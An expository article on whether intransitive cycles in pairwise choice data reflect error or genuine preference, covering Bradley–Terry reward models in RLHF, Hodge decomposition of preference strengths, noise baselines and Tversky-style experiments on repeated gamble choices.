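# Whether cyclic preferences are error or signal when recovering an objective

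## What a cyclic component is and why its meaning is disputed

An analyst infers an objective from someone's choices by finding a function that would account for them. Usually the person chooses between two options at a time, for many pairs. The analyst then gives every option a number so that the person tends to pick the option with the higher number. Economists call such a function a utility, and AI researchers call it a reward. A decision-maker or an AI system can then pursue it as an objective in cases the person was never asked about.

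A person may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this preference cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The usual practice is to fit the closest scores available and discard the part of the choices they don't reproduce. Little is lost if that part consists of mistakes. But if it reflects something the person cares about that one number per option can't express, the fitted objective misdescribes the person, and a system that pursues it acts on that misdescription.

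### The Bradley–Terry model

The most common way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It works with log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. Log-odds of zero mean an even split. A value of 0.4 corresponds to choosing the first option about 60% of the time, 1.0 to about 73%, and a minus sign means that the second option is the favourite. The model has a single equation, which must hold for every pair:

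log-odds of choosing A over B = score of A − score of B

The analyst takes the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Developers of language models use the same equation in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these labels and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the standard choice for fitting the reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early system, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the language model on about 31,000 prompts. Later training recipes have many more stages, some of which use problems with checkable answers,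 but DeepSeek's R1 recipe still ends with a round that includes reward models for general preferences.

Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well, so a fault in the scores carries over into the trained system. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference, and adds that annotators may differ too much for one reward to represent all their preferences.

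### Splitting the preference strengths

A preference strength is a signed number for each pair of options, positive if the chooser favours the first. The usual measure is log-odds. Suppose one person's choices among three options give strengths of 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. The preference for C over A is weaker than the other two, but it makes the preferences cyclic.

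The strengths around the triangle add up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, a sum called the curl. If the strengths are differences between scores, the curl is always zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that one score per option fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop. Similarly, a single list of prices can account for a set of exchange rates only if trading around a loop yields no profit.

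*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2010) splits the observed strengths into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that contains the curl of 2.4. The method finds the scores whose differences are closest to the observed strengths, measured by the sum of squared gaps. Those differences form the consistent component, or gradient part. Subtracting them from the observed strengths leaves the cyclic component, or residual. Replacing the observed strengths with the consistent component is called the projection. For a triangle with equal data on each pair, the projection divides the curl by three and subtracts the result, here 0.8, from each strength.

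| Pair | Observed strength | Consistent component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum (curl) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Scores of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C give the consistent column. The consistent and cyclic components are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the observed strengths, which is 1.0² + 1.0² + 0.4² = 2.16. The cyclic component accounts for 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 of this, or about 89%, and the consistent component accounts for the remaining 0.24.

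In the row for C over A, the person picks C about 60% of the time, but the fitted scores imply that the person picks A about 60% of the time. A system that pursues these scores would therefore choose A over C, although the only direct evidence on that pair favors C.

A Bradley–Terry fit behaves almost the same way. When each pair is compared equally often, it gives scores of about 0.18, 0 and −0.18, and Xing shows that the fit approaches the projection as the strengths become small. The general version of the projection weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, and these weights can determine the ranking. If the choice rates in the example stay the same but the analyst collects ten times as many comparisons of C with A as of either other pair, the projection reverses the earlier order, putting C first, B second and A last.

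The cyclic component can be non-zero even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Xing, scaled here for round numbers, the preference for A over B has a strength of 0.3, A over C 0.3 and B over C 1.5. Every pair agrees with the ranking ABC. But the sum around the triangle is 0.3 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.5, so the cyclic component is 0.5 on each pair, and the fitted scores are 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because of its large margin over C, even though the person prefers A to B.

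*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a more lenient condition, under which a reward model can represent preferences if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This condition concerns only the direction of each majority. In Xing's example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 would get every direction right. A Bradley–Terry fit must also account for the sizes of the majorities, and can get a direction wrong as a result.

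Checking triangles is enough to rule out inconsistency only if the data cover every pair of options. When some pairs are missing, every triangle can be consistent while a longer loop is not. Jiang and colleagues draw such a network with six options, in which the loop through all six is inconsistent.

In real data, the cyclic component can be far smaller than 89%. Xing found that it made up 4.2% of the total squared strength in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%.

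### Deleting the remainder or modelling it

Some researchers treat cycles as errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a filter that removes the most cycle-prone comparisons before a language model trains on the rest. The rationale is that an incorrect comparison contradicts many correct ones and so takes part in more cycles than a correct one does. This reasoning seems sound if a correct overall ranking exists, but it can't show that one does, because it defines "correct" as "in agreement with the global ranking".

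*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports experiments in which removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), and interprets this as a sign that most observed cycles are artefacts of noise. The improvement is a reason to remove cycles for those purposes, but it is weaker evidence about what caused them. Selecting a response or ranking models requires a winner or an order, and a cycle that people would repeat every time interferes with that about as much as one caused by a mistake.

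By contrast, Jiang and colleagues caution that cyclic inconsistencies are "not necessarily due to error or noise" and may be inherent in the data, even when one person judges by several criteria. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says human preferences cycle because the dominant attribute changes from one comparison to the next. Someone choosing among three flats might compare two of the pairs by rent and the third by noise.

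Huang and colleagues build the remainder into the reward model. The model gives each answer an ordinary score and a list of numbers, which it uses to compute a cyclic term for any pair of answers. Training fits the scores and the cyclic terms to the same comparisons. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, their version improved on plain Bradley–Terry, with a reported gain of 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The gain is modest, and they single out the model's performance on ties, which are different from cycles. Even a larger gain would show only that the remainder contains something predictable, which could still be error because people make predictable mistakes.

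### One table of choices, three explanations

Part of the disagreement arises because very different choosers can produce the same record of pairwise choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

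Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, traces the cycle to the individual rankings. Each pair scores +1 if the voter prefers the first option and −1 otherwise. The ranking ABC then gives +1 for A over B, +1 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which sum to 1. So even one consistent ranking has a cyclic component of one third on each pair, masked by a larger consistent component. Adding the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB cancels the consistent components and leaves the cyclic ones, which add up because they all run in the same direction.

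Expressed as choice rates, the Condorcet pattern looks like this:

| Pair | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 |
| B over C | 2/3 |
| C over A | 2/3 |

Each strength is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Because all three are equal, the whole pattern is cyclic, and the projection gives A, B and C identical scores. An analyst who looked only at those scores would conclude that the chooser is indifferent.

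Three equal-sized groups of annotators, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, could have produced this table if each comparison went to an annotator picked at random. The cycle would then come from disagreement between the groups, even though no individual annotator has cyclic preferences.

A single person with a stable cycle could also have produced it. Such a person always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but carelessly gives the opposite answer one time in three.

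The table also fits one person whose ranking changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and offers her two of three meeting places each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times each. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of those days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking by distance is consistent on each day, and over the week it goes through the same three orders as Condorcet's voters.

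Choice rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, shows this with invented data in which one person answers all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In one version, the person follows a consistent ranking in every round, using each of three orders 33 or 34 times. In the other, the person is cyclic in every round, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. The choice rates in the two versions agree to within a percentage point, so distinguishing them requires a record of which answers occurred together in each round. A similar problem arises when annotators are pooled. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

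The rates do set one limit. Someone who always answers from a consistent ranking, however often that ranking changes, must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P is the probability of the choice. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies this condition to people, animals and language models alike, and the arithmetic is the same for a group whose members each hold one ranking. The two-thirds table gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. The earlier example, with strengths of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, gives 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.40 = 1.06, which exceeds it. If those rates were exact, changing rankings and disagreeing groups could not explain them. In practice they would be estimates from a finite number of choices, and an excess of 0.06 is easy to get by chance.

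### What "error or signal" runs together

Asking whether a cyclic component is error or signal combines three questions that can have different answers.

A cyclic pattern that came from accidental slips should shrink or change direction when the same agent, whether a person, a group or an AI system, faces the same pairs again. The adviser's pattern would instead come back every week of the term.

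Repeating the comparisons does not show whether the cyclic component comes from the adviser, the person with a stable cycle, or three groups that disagree. Xing adds another possible cause, uneven attention. A person may value A, B and C consistently but find the relevant difference easy to see in one pair and hard to see in another, so that a large difference in value shows up as a nearly even split. The resulting cyclic component is systematic, so no amount of further data of the same kind would remove it, but it gives no information about what the person values.

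An agent who learns that three of her choices form a cycle may call one of them a mistake and change it, or she may keep all three and explain why each was right given the alternative on offer. Whether she stands by the cycle often depends on its cause, since it is hard to defend or disown a pattern without knowing what it consists of. Looking for the cause is of little use if the cycle disappears when she is asked again.

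## Measuring the cyclic component and comparing it with noise

Asking the same questions again takes time and money, so an analyst can first use the choices already collected to measure the cyclic component and compare it with what chance alone would produce. If people have no preferences among ten options and pick at random, about 80% of the squared strength in the results is cyclic on average.

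### From choices to a remainder

Jiang and colleagues fit the scores by least squares. At the best fit, the gaps between observed strengths and score differences must add up to zero for each option, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. If the data cover every pair equally and the scores sum to zero, this condition gives a simple formula for n options:

score of A = (sum of A's strengths against all the other options) / n

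The score is an average in which A's strength against itself counts as zero. When the data are voters' rankings, the formula ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. If some pairs are missing or have more data than others, the analyst has to solve n linear equations instead, which is still quick.

Because each option's gaps cancel in the cyclic component, no option does well or badly overall. An option with an advantage over one rival has an offsetting disadvantage against others. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) explain this in terms of betting. If a tournament's results are purely cyclic, nobody can expect to profit by backing a favourite against all its opponents.

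### Triangles and longer loops

When some pairs have not been compared, part of the remainder may run only around loops longer than a triangle. Jiang and colleagues call this part harmonic. In a simple example from Strang and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. All four scores are zero by symmetry. No three options have data on all their pairs, so there are no triangles and the entire remainder is harmonic.

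Adding a comparison of A with C would change this, because it would divide the loop into the triangles ABC and ACD. A choice rate of 99% is 4.6 in log-odds, so the strengths around the original loop add up to about 18.4. The strength of the new comparison enters the two triangles' curls with opposite signs, so the curls also add up to about 18.4 whatever that strength is, and at least one of them must be large. How much of a remainder is harmonic therefore depends on which comparisons are missing, so it seems sensible to follow Strang and colleagues, who define curl for loops of any length and see no fundamental difference between triangles and longer loops.

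Harmonic parts are unlikely when most pairs of items have been compared. In the film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition, about 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but at least one viewer had rated both films in about 99.8% of the pairs.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the harmonic part is small, so that most of the remainder lies in triangles, the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but unreliable among close neighbours. For example, diners may have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still agree almost unanimously that the second group is better. This pattern is plausible for food, but a small harmonic part is weak evidence for it. When every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is always zero, even if the largest curl is in a triangle containing both the first and last options in the ranking.

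The relative curl used by Jiang and colleagues is more useful. It divides a third of a triangle's curl by the score difference for one of the triangle's pairs. A value above 1 in size means that the cyclic effect in that triangle is larger than the score difference. They computed it for six films in the Netflix data, and only two values, 3.6 and 4.1, exceeded 1. Both concerned *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films did depend on the method used. *Witness* came out ahead under two ways of measuring strength, and *October Sky* under a third and in the plain average of the ratings.

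### A cyclic component without a cycle

Xing's example showed that one large margin can put the wrong option first. The error is larger when the log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. A beats each of the others about 55% of the time and B beats C about 88% of the time, so the ranking ABC agrees with every comparison. The formula gives scores of 0.4/3 = 0.13 for A, 1.8/3 = 0.60 for B and −2.2/3 = −0.73 for C.

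| Pair | Observed strength | Consistent component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.47 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −0.87 | 0.67 |

The projection ranks B first, and under the fitted scores A would beat B only 39% of the time. About a third of the squared strength is cyclic.

If A has strength g against both rivals and B has strength d against C, the formula gives A a score of 2g/3 and B a score of (d − g)/3. B therefore comes first whenever d is more than three times g.

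Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show the same failure in Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rest on the Bradley–Terry equation. In their family of three-player games, the first player beats both of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the games are transitive, meaning that if one player usually beats a second who usually beats a third, the first usually beats the third. But the games are not always additive, which would require a curl of zero. When γ is close to one half and δ is close to 1, Elo gives the second player the highest rating. In the table's example, γ is about 0.55 and δ is about 0.88.

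Their remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency:

log-odds of A over B = (consistency of A) × (consistency of B) × (strength of A − strength of B)

If every consistency is positive, the stronger option is always the favourite, so no cycle can arise, but the log-odds need not add up. Strengths of 9, 6 and 0 with consistencies of 1/15, 1 and 1/3 reproduce the three log-odds in the table exactly. On this account, A is the strongest option, but its results are erratic.

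Two numbers per option are enough to fit any three comparisons, so an exact fit to three is no evidence for the model. Bertrand and colleagues therefore tested it on a collection of games between computer programs, hiding 20% of the pairings and predicting their results. On average, their model predicted better than both Elo and an earlier extension of Elo with more parameters. The gains were largest in games that experts already regarded as cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. In games with randomly generated results, extra parameters made the predictions worse because the model fitted noise.

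They also fitted the model to human play, using 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. For chess, the fitted model became fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. For StarCraft II, it remained less transitive than for chess even with a minimum of 200 games. The chess result suggests that much of the apparent cyclicity in sparser data was noise. But players who meet that often may also differ from other players, so we can't attribute the whole change to better estimates.

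Their method can also produce cyclic components when the results contain no cycles. It breaks a table of results into pieces, each of which is either transitive or cyclic. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct a transitive game for which all the pieces are cyclic. An analyst who wants to know whether preferences contain a cycle has to look at which option is preferred in each comparison.

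### How the scale and the fitting rule matter

The size of the remainder depends on how the analyst measures preference strength. Instead of log-odds, one could use the choice rate minus one half. Suppose A beats both B and C 70% of the time and B beats C 96% of the time:

| Measure of strength | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.78 | −1.34 | 29% |
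| Choice rate minus one half | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.22 | 24% |

B comes first on the log-odds scale and A on the other. Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%, so B's win over C counts for more. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A first here, although it also uses log-odds, because its ranking follows total wins when the numbers of comparisons are equal. A's choice rates add up to 1.40, against 1.26 for B.

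Jiang and colleagues found that the remainder for the six films depended heavily on the scale. Their cyclicity ratio, the squared size of the remainder divided by that of the observed strengths, was 0.30 when they recorded only which film each viewer rated higher, 0.77 when they used the difference in stars and 1.15 when they used the ratio of the ratings. A share of the total can't exceed 1, so at least the last figure can't fit their definition, but the effect of scale is still clear.

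Vadori and Savani protect the ranking by compressing the strengths so that large ones are not much bigger than small ones, computing Elo ratings, and then reversing the compression. They prove that with enough compression this preserves the order of any transitive game without ties. With n options, least-squares scores preserve the order if the largest strength is less than n/(n − 2) times the smallest. The limit is 3 for three options, as in the example, but only 1.25 for ten. Such strong compression makes nearly all preferences look equally strong, so the resulting scores show little beyond the order of the options.

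The recovered scores also depend on the fitting rule. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise Ranking*, compared least squares with two alternatives. The principal eigenvector method, which is common in business decision-making, gives more weight to an option's results against high-scoring opponents. The tropical eigenvector method chooses scores that make the largest single gap as small as possible. All three methods recover the same scores if the strengths are perfectly consistent, and they also agree whenever there are only three options. But Tran proves that with four or more options, for any two of the methods and any two rankings, some set of comparisons makes one method produce the first ranking and the other method produce the second.

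In one of Tran's examples with four options, least squares gives the order C, D, A, B and the tropical eigenvector gives A, C, B, D. A standard consistency index for the data is 0.07, below the recommended limit of 0.1. But if we take logarithms of the ratios and split them into cyclic and non-cyclic parts, the cyclic part makes up about 87% of the squared strength. The index is low because all the preferences are weak, so the inconsistencies are small in absolute terms even though they make up most of the pattern. Both the size of the cyclic component and its share are therefore worth reporting. Tran's theorem shows that the two methods can disagree in this way, but not how often they do under realistic noise.

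The choice of pairs can affect the scores as much as the choice of method. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that if the log-odds are not additive, the ratings Elo settles on depend on how often each pair of players meets. Their proof uses schedules with no loops. In the example where the log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, comparing only A with B and A with C puts A 0.2 above both of the others. Comparing only A with C and B with C puts B 1.8 above A. Both sets of scores fit their data with no remainder, because inconsistency can only show up when the comparisons form a closed loop.

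### How much of the noise is cyclic

Suppose each observed strength is a true strength plus a random error, and the errors are independent with the same variance v. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected sum of the squared errors is v × n(n − 1)/2.

Errors of this kind favour no particular pattern, so they contribute v on average to each independent dimension in which the strengths can vary. The consistent component has n − 1 dimensions, because there are n scores but adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions are cyclic. Dividing this by the number of pairs gives

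expected cyclic share of the noise = (n − 2)/n

| Options | Pairs | Cyclic dimensions | Cyclic share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| 20 | 190 | 171 | 90% |

As part of a more general result, Strang and colleagues show that the expected squared size of the observed cyclic component equals that of the true one plus v times the number of cyclic dimensions. Noise therefore makes preferences look more cyclic than they are, and the effect grows quickly with the number of options.

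These percentages are shares of the noise, not of the observed strengths. If some options are much better than others, the true differences between them make up most of the observed strengths. Noise could therefore account for the cyclic share of only about 2.5% in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith proposed an older measure that ignores the size of preferences and counts circular triads, meaning sets of three options whose preferences form a cycle. If the data contain one winner for every pair, the count follows from each option's record:

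number of circular triads = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × sum of (wins − losses)²

With three options in a cycle, every option has one win and one loss, so the sum is zero and the formula gives 3 × 8/24 = 1. For a consistent ranking, the differences between wins and losses are 2, 0 and −2. Their squares sum to 8, so the formula gives 1 − 8/8 = 0.

With complete data, the count of circular triads determines the size of the cyclic component. If every win is recorded as +1 and every loss as −1, a triangle's curl has absolute value 3 if the triad is circular and 1 otherwise. The squared size of the cyclic component is the sum of all squared curls divided by n. Ten options form 120 triangles, so the squared size is 12 plus 0.8 for every circular triad, out of a total of 45. Random choices make a quarter of these triangles circular on average, or 30, which gives an average of 36 out of 45, the same 80%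 as before. As in Zwicker's analysis, a perfectly consistent ranking still leaves a cyclic component, here 12 out of 45, or 27%.

A count well below 30 is good evidence that the choices aren't random. Under random choice the standard deviation is about 4.7, so 15 circular triads would be more than three standard deviations below 30. That would show that a ranking explains some of the choices, but not whether the 15 cycles are mistakes.

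The count of circular triads also treats all cycles alike. Strang and colleagues compare a cycle in which every preference is 51% with one in which every preference is 99%. Each has one circular triad, but the cyclic component has a size of 0.07 in the first and 7.96 in the second. If A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only 51% of the time, there is no circular triad, but the cyclic component still has a size of about 5.3.

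### A test with ten options

To test whether there is anything beyond a consistent component, the analyst needs an estimate of the noise. Suppose people cast 100 votes on each of the 45 pairs among ten options, and that the votes are close to even. The variance of an estimated log-odds is approximately

1 / (number of votes × p × (1 − p))

where p is the choice rate. Here it is 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04. There are 36 cyclic dimensions, so noise alone would give the cyclic component an expected squared size of 36 × 0.04 = 1.44.

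If the errors are roughly normal, the squared size divided by 0.04 has a chi-square distribution with 36 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 51.0 only 5% of the time, so the threshold for the squared size is 51.0 × 0.04 = 2.04. A measured value of 3.0 would be well above that. Subtracting the expected noise would then leave 3.0 − 1.44 = 1.56 as an estimate of the squared size of the true cyclic component.

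A value below 2.04 doesn't show that the preferences are consistent. The test has a roughly 80% chance of detecting a true cyclic component with a squared size of about 1, which corresponds to about 0.15 on every pair, enough to move a choice rate from 50% to 54%. A cycle among only a few options is easier to miss. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each, and all the other pairs are even, the squared size is only about 0.5 and the test detects it about 40% of the time.

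Testing the triangle ABC alone would be more powerful. Its curl is about 1.2 and the noise in it has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.04) = 0.35, so the curl is about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. This is strong evidence if the analyst already had a reason to examine these three options before seeing the results. If the analyst picked the most cyclic of the 120 triangles after seeing the results, the evidence is borderline, because a correction for 120 tests requires about 3.5 standard deviations. The number of votes matters just as much. A triangle with strengths of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 would be about six standard deviations from zero with 100 votes per pair, but only two with ten.

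The calculation assumes that all pairs have the same variance, which fails when some votes are lopsided. The variance is 0.11 at a choice rate of 90% and about 1 at 99%, which is 25 times the value for an even split. If the vote is unanimous, the log-odds are infinite. One solution is to weight each squared gap by the inverse of its variance. Another is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of the votes under the Bradley–Terry model with their probability if every pair has its own choice rate. Twice the difference in log-likelihood has approximately the same chi-square distribution with 36 degrees of freedom. This is the usual test of whether the Bradley–Terry model fits, and it can handle unanimous pairs, although the approximation is poor if there are many of them. Hamilton and colleagues propose a separate statistic for the degree of intransitivity in a game and check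 it on simulated data.

### Votes that are not independent

The test also assumes that the votes are independent, which is probably the assumption that fails most often in practice. Suppose the 100 votes on each pair come from ten annotators who vote ten times each, and that two votes by the same annotator on the same pair have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the expected squared size of the cyclic component from 1.44 to about 2.7. Even with no true cyclic component, the result would exceed the threshold of 2.04 nearly nine times in ten.

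Dependence between different pairs can have the opposite effect. If the voters see an unusually good example of option A, A does better against every opponent. This error looks exactly like a higher score for A, so it goes into the consistent component, not the cyclic one. The threshold of 2.04 is then too high, and the test may miss real cycles. Strang and colleagues' general rule is that the expected noise in the cyclic component depends on all the variances and on the correlations between pairs. An analyst who knows these can calculate the right baseline.

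The order in which people see the options can also distort the estimate of the noise. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (Magnot, 2026) covers cases where the judgment of A against B is not the inverse of the judgment of B against A. The usual treatment averages the two and discards the discrepancy. Magnot's model divides the discrepancy into a systematic part, due to a shift in the scale of judgment, and a random part. Both treatments give the same scores, but the usual one may count the systematic part as noise and overstate the uncertainty. The model doesn't test for cycles, but a better estimate of the noise would make such a test more accurate.

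### Correlated results and missing pairs

A cyclic share close to the noise baseline doesn't prove that the pattern is noise. Strang and colleagues show this with a model in which each competitor has a set of traits, drawn at random from the same population, and the traits of two competitors determine the log-odds between them. There is no sampling noise in the model. The expected squared size of the cyclic component, as a share of the expected total, is

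(1 − 2ρ) × (number of cyclic dimensions / number of pairs)

where ρ is the correlation between A's log-odds against B and A's log-odds against C. It can range from 0 to 1/2. If a single score determines everything, A's score contributes half of the variance in each of its results, so ρ is 1/2 and the cyclic component vanishes. If A's result against B gives no indication of how A will do against C, ρ is 0. This happens when every competitor is randomly assigned rock, paper or scissors. With ten competitors the expected cyclic share is then 80%, exactly as for pure noise. The share alone can't separate the two cases, but the absolute size can, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate and the rock-paper-scissors pattern doesn't.

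The formula gives an average, and small groups can differ widely from it. Three competitors with randomly assigned moves form a cycle only if all three moves are different, which happens in 6 of the 27 possible assignments. The other 21 have no cyclic component.

Strang and colleagues also calculated the correlation ρ for simulated contests with between 1 and 25 traits. In one version, the trait with the largest gap between the two competitors decided the contest, and in the other, the trait with the smallest gap did. They tried three trait distributions for each version, and in all six cases ρ fell as the number of traits grew, so the results became more cyclic. ρ was higher when the largest gap decided the contest, because a competitor with one outstanding trait could rely on it against most opponents.

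Finally, the formula shows why analysts shouldn't fill in missing pairs at random. The number of cyclic dimensions is the number of pairs with data, minus the number of options, plus one. If the data cover 15 of the 45 pairs among ten options, there are 6 cyclic dimensions, and independent noise would be 40% cyclic. Filling in the other 30 pairs with independent random values raises the number of cyclic dimensions to 36 and the share to 80%, because each random value closes a new loop and is independent of the real comparisons in it. Earlier simulations had found that this practice overstates intransitivity, and Strang and colleagues prove that it does so on average.

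## Testing whether one agent's cycles repeat

Most of the evidence on whether people's cycles repeat comes from experiments with gambles, in which each participant makes the same choices many times.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
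|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to favour the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and the better chance when comparing a with e. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

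He first screened 18 Harvard students in a session with three repetitions of each pair. Eight of them chose e over a and also chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbours, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and all the cycles ran in the predicted direction.

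The screening makes the experiment a poor measure of how common cycles are, but it doesn't undermine the result for any one student, because the main sessions used fresh choices. In a separate group of 36 unscreened students, 13 met the screening criterion. Only 6 met it when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he made the steps in the prize smaller, so the cycles depended heavily on how he spaced the options.

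### Weak stochastic transitivity

Tversky tested whether the choices satisfied a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must also choose A over C at least half the time. Someone who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair will satisfy this condition in the long run. She might still violate it by chance in 20 answers per pair, so Tversky ran a significance test. He rejected the condition for five of the eight students at the 5% level.

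Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985. Tversky had compared his test statistic with the usual chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply here because some of the best-fitting rates are exactly one half, on the edge of what the condition allows. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that only one student's violation was significant under the correct distribution. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson ran a Bayesian comparison of models, which again favoured Tversky's conclusion.

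The corrected test checks for a violation anywhere among the five gambles, but Tversky had predicted one particular cycle. Three of his eight students followed that cycle at least 15 times out of 20 on each of its five links. If a student satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, her true rate on at least one of these links is one half or less, and she would reach 15 out of 20 on that link at most about 2% of the time. Three such results among eight students are very unlikely to be luck if the repeated answers were independent, so they are good evidence that some of the students violated the condition.

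But a violation doesn't prove that a student ever had cyclic preferences. The adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place also violated weak stochastic transitivity, because her ranking changed from day to day.

### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a test that allows for changing rankings. It uses the limit on choice rates from the first section, which is known as the triangle inequality. Written around the loop, the limit is

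P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle. With five options there are 20 such inequalities, and if all of them hold, some mixture of consistent rankings reproduces the choice rates exactly.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of the inequalities, but only the third student did so by more than chance would explain (p = 0.01). This student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time, which adds up to 2.35.

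Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set with equal average payouts, and a third set with prizes such as films and sandwiches. Each student made every comparison 20 times. Only one student significantly violated the inequalities, and did so on both sets of money gambles but not on the third set. Two significant results in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce.

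To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 choosers with rates drawn at random from outside the limits, and it detected 77% of them. But rates drawn at random can be far more extreme than those of a real person with a moderate cycle. Someone who always has the cyclic preference but errs on a quarter of her answers has a sum of 2.25, with a standard error of about 0.17 after 20 answers per pair, so the test would often miss her. If she errs on a third of her answers, the sum is exactly 2, which is within the limits, and no amount of data would reveal the cycle.

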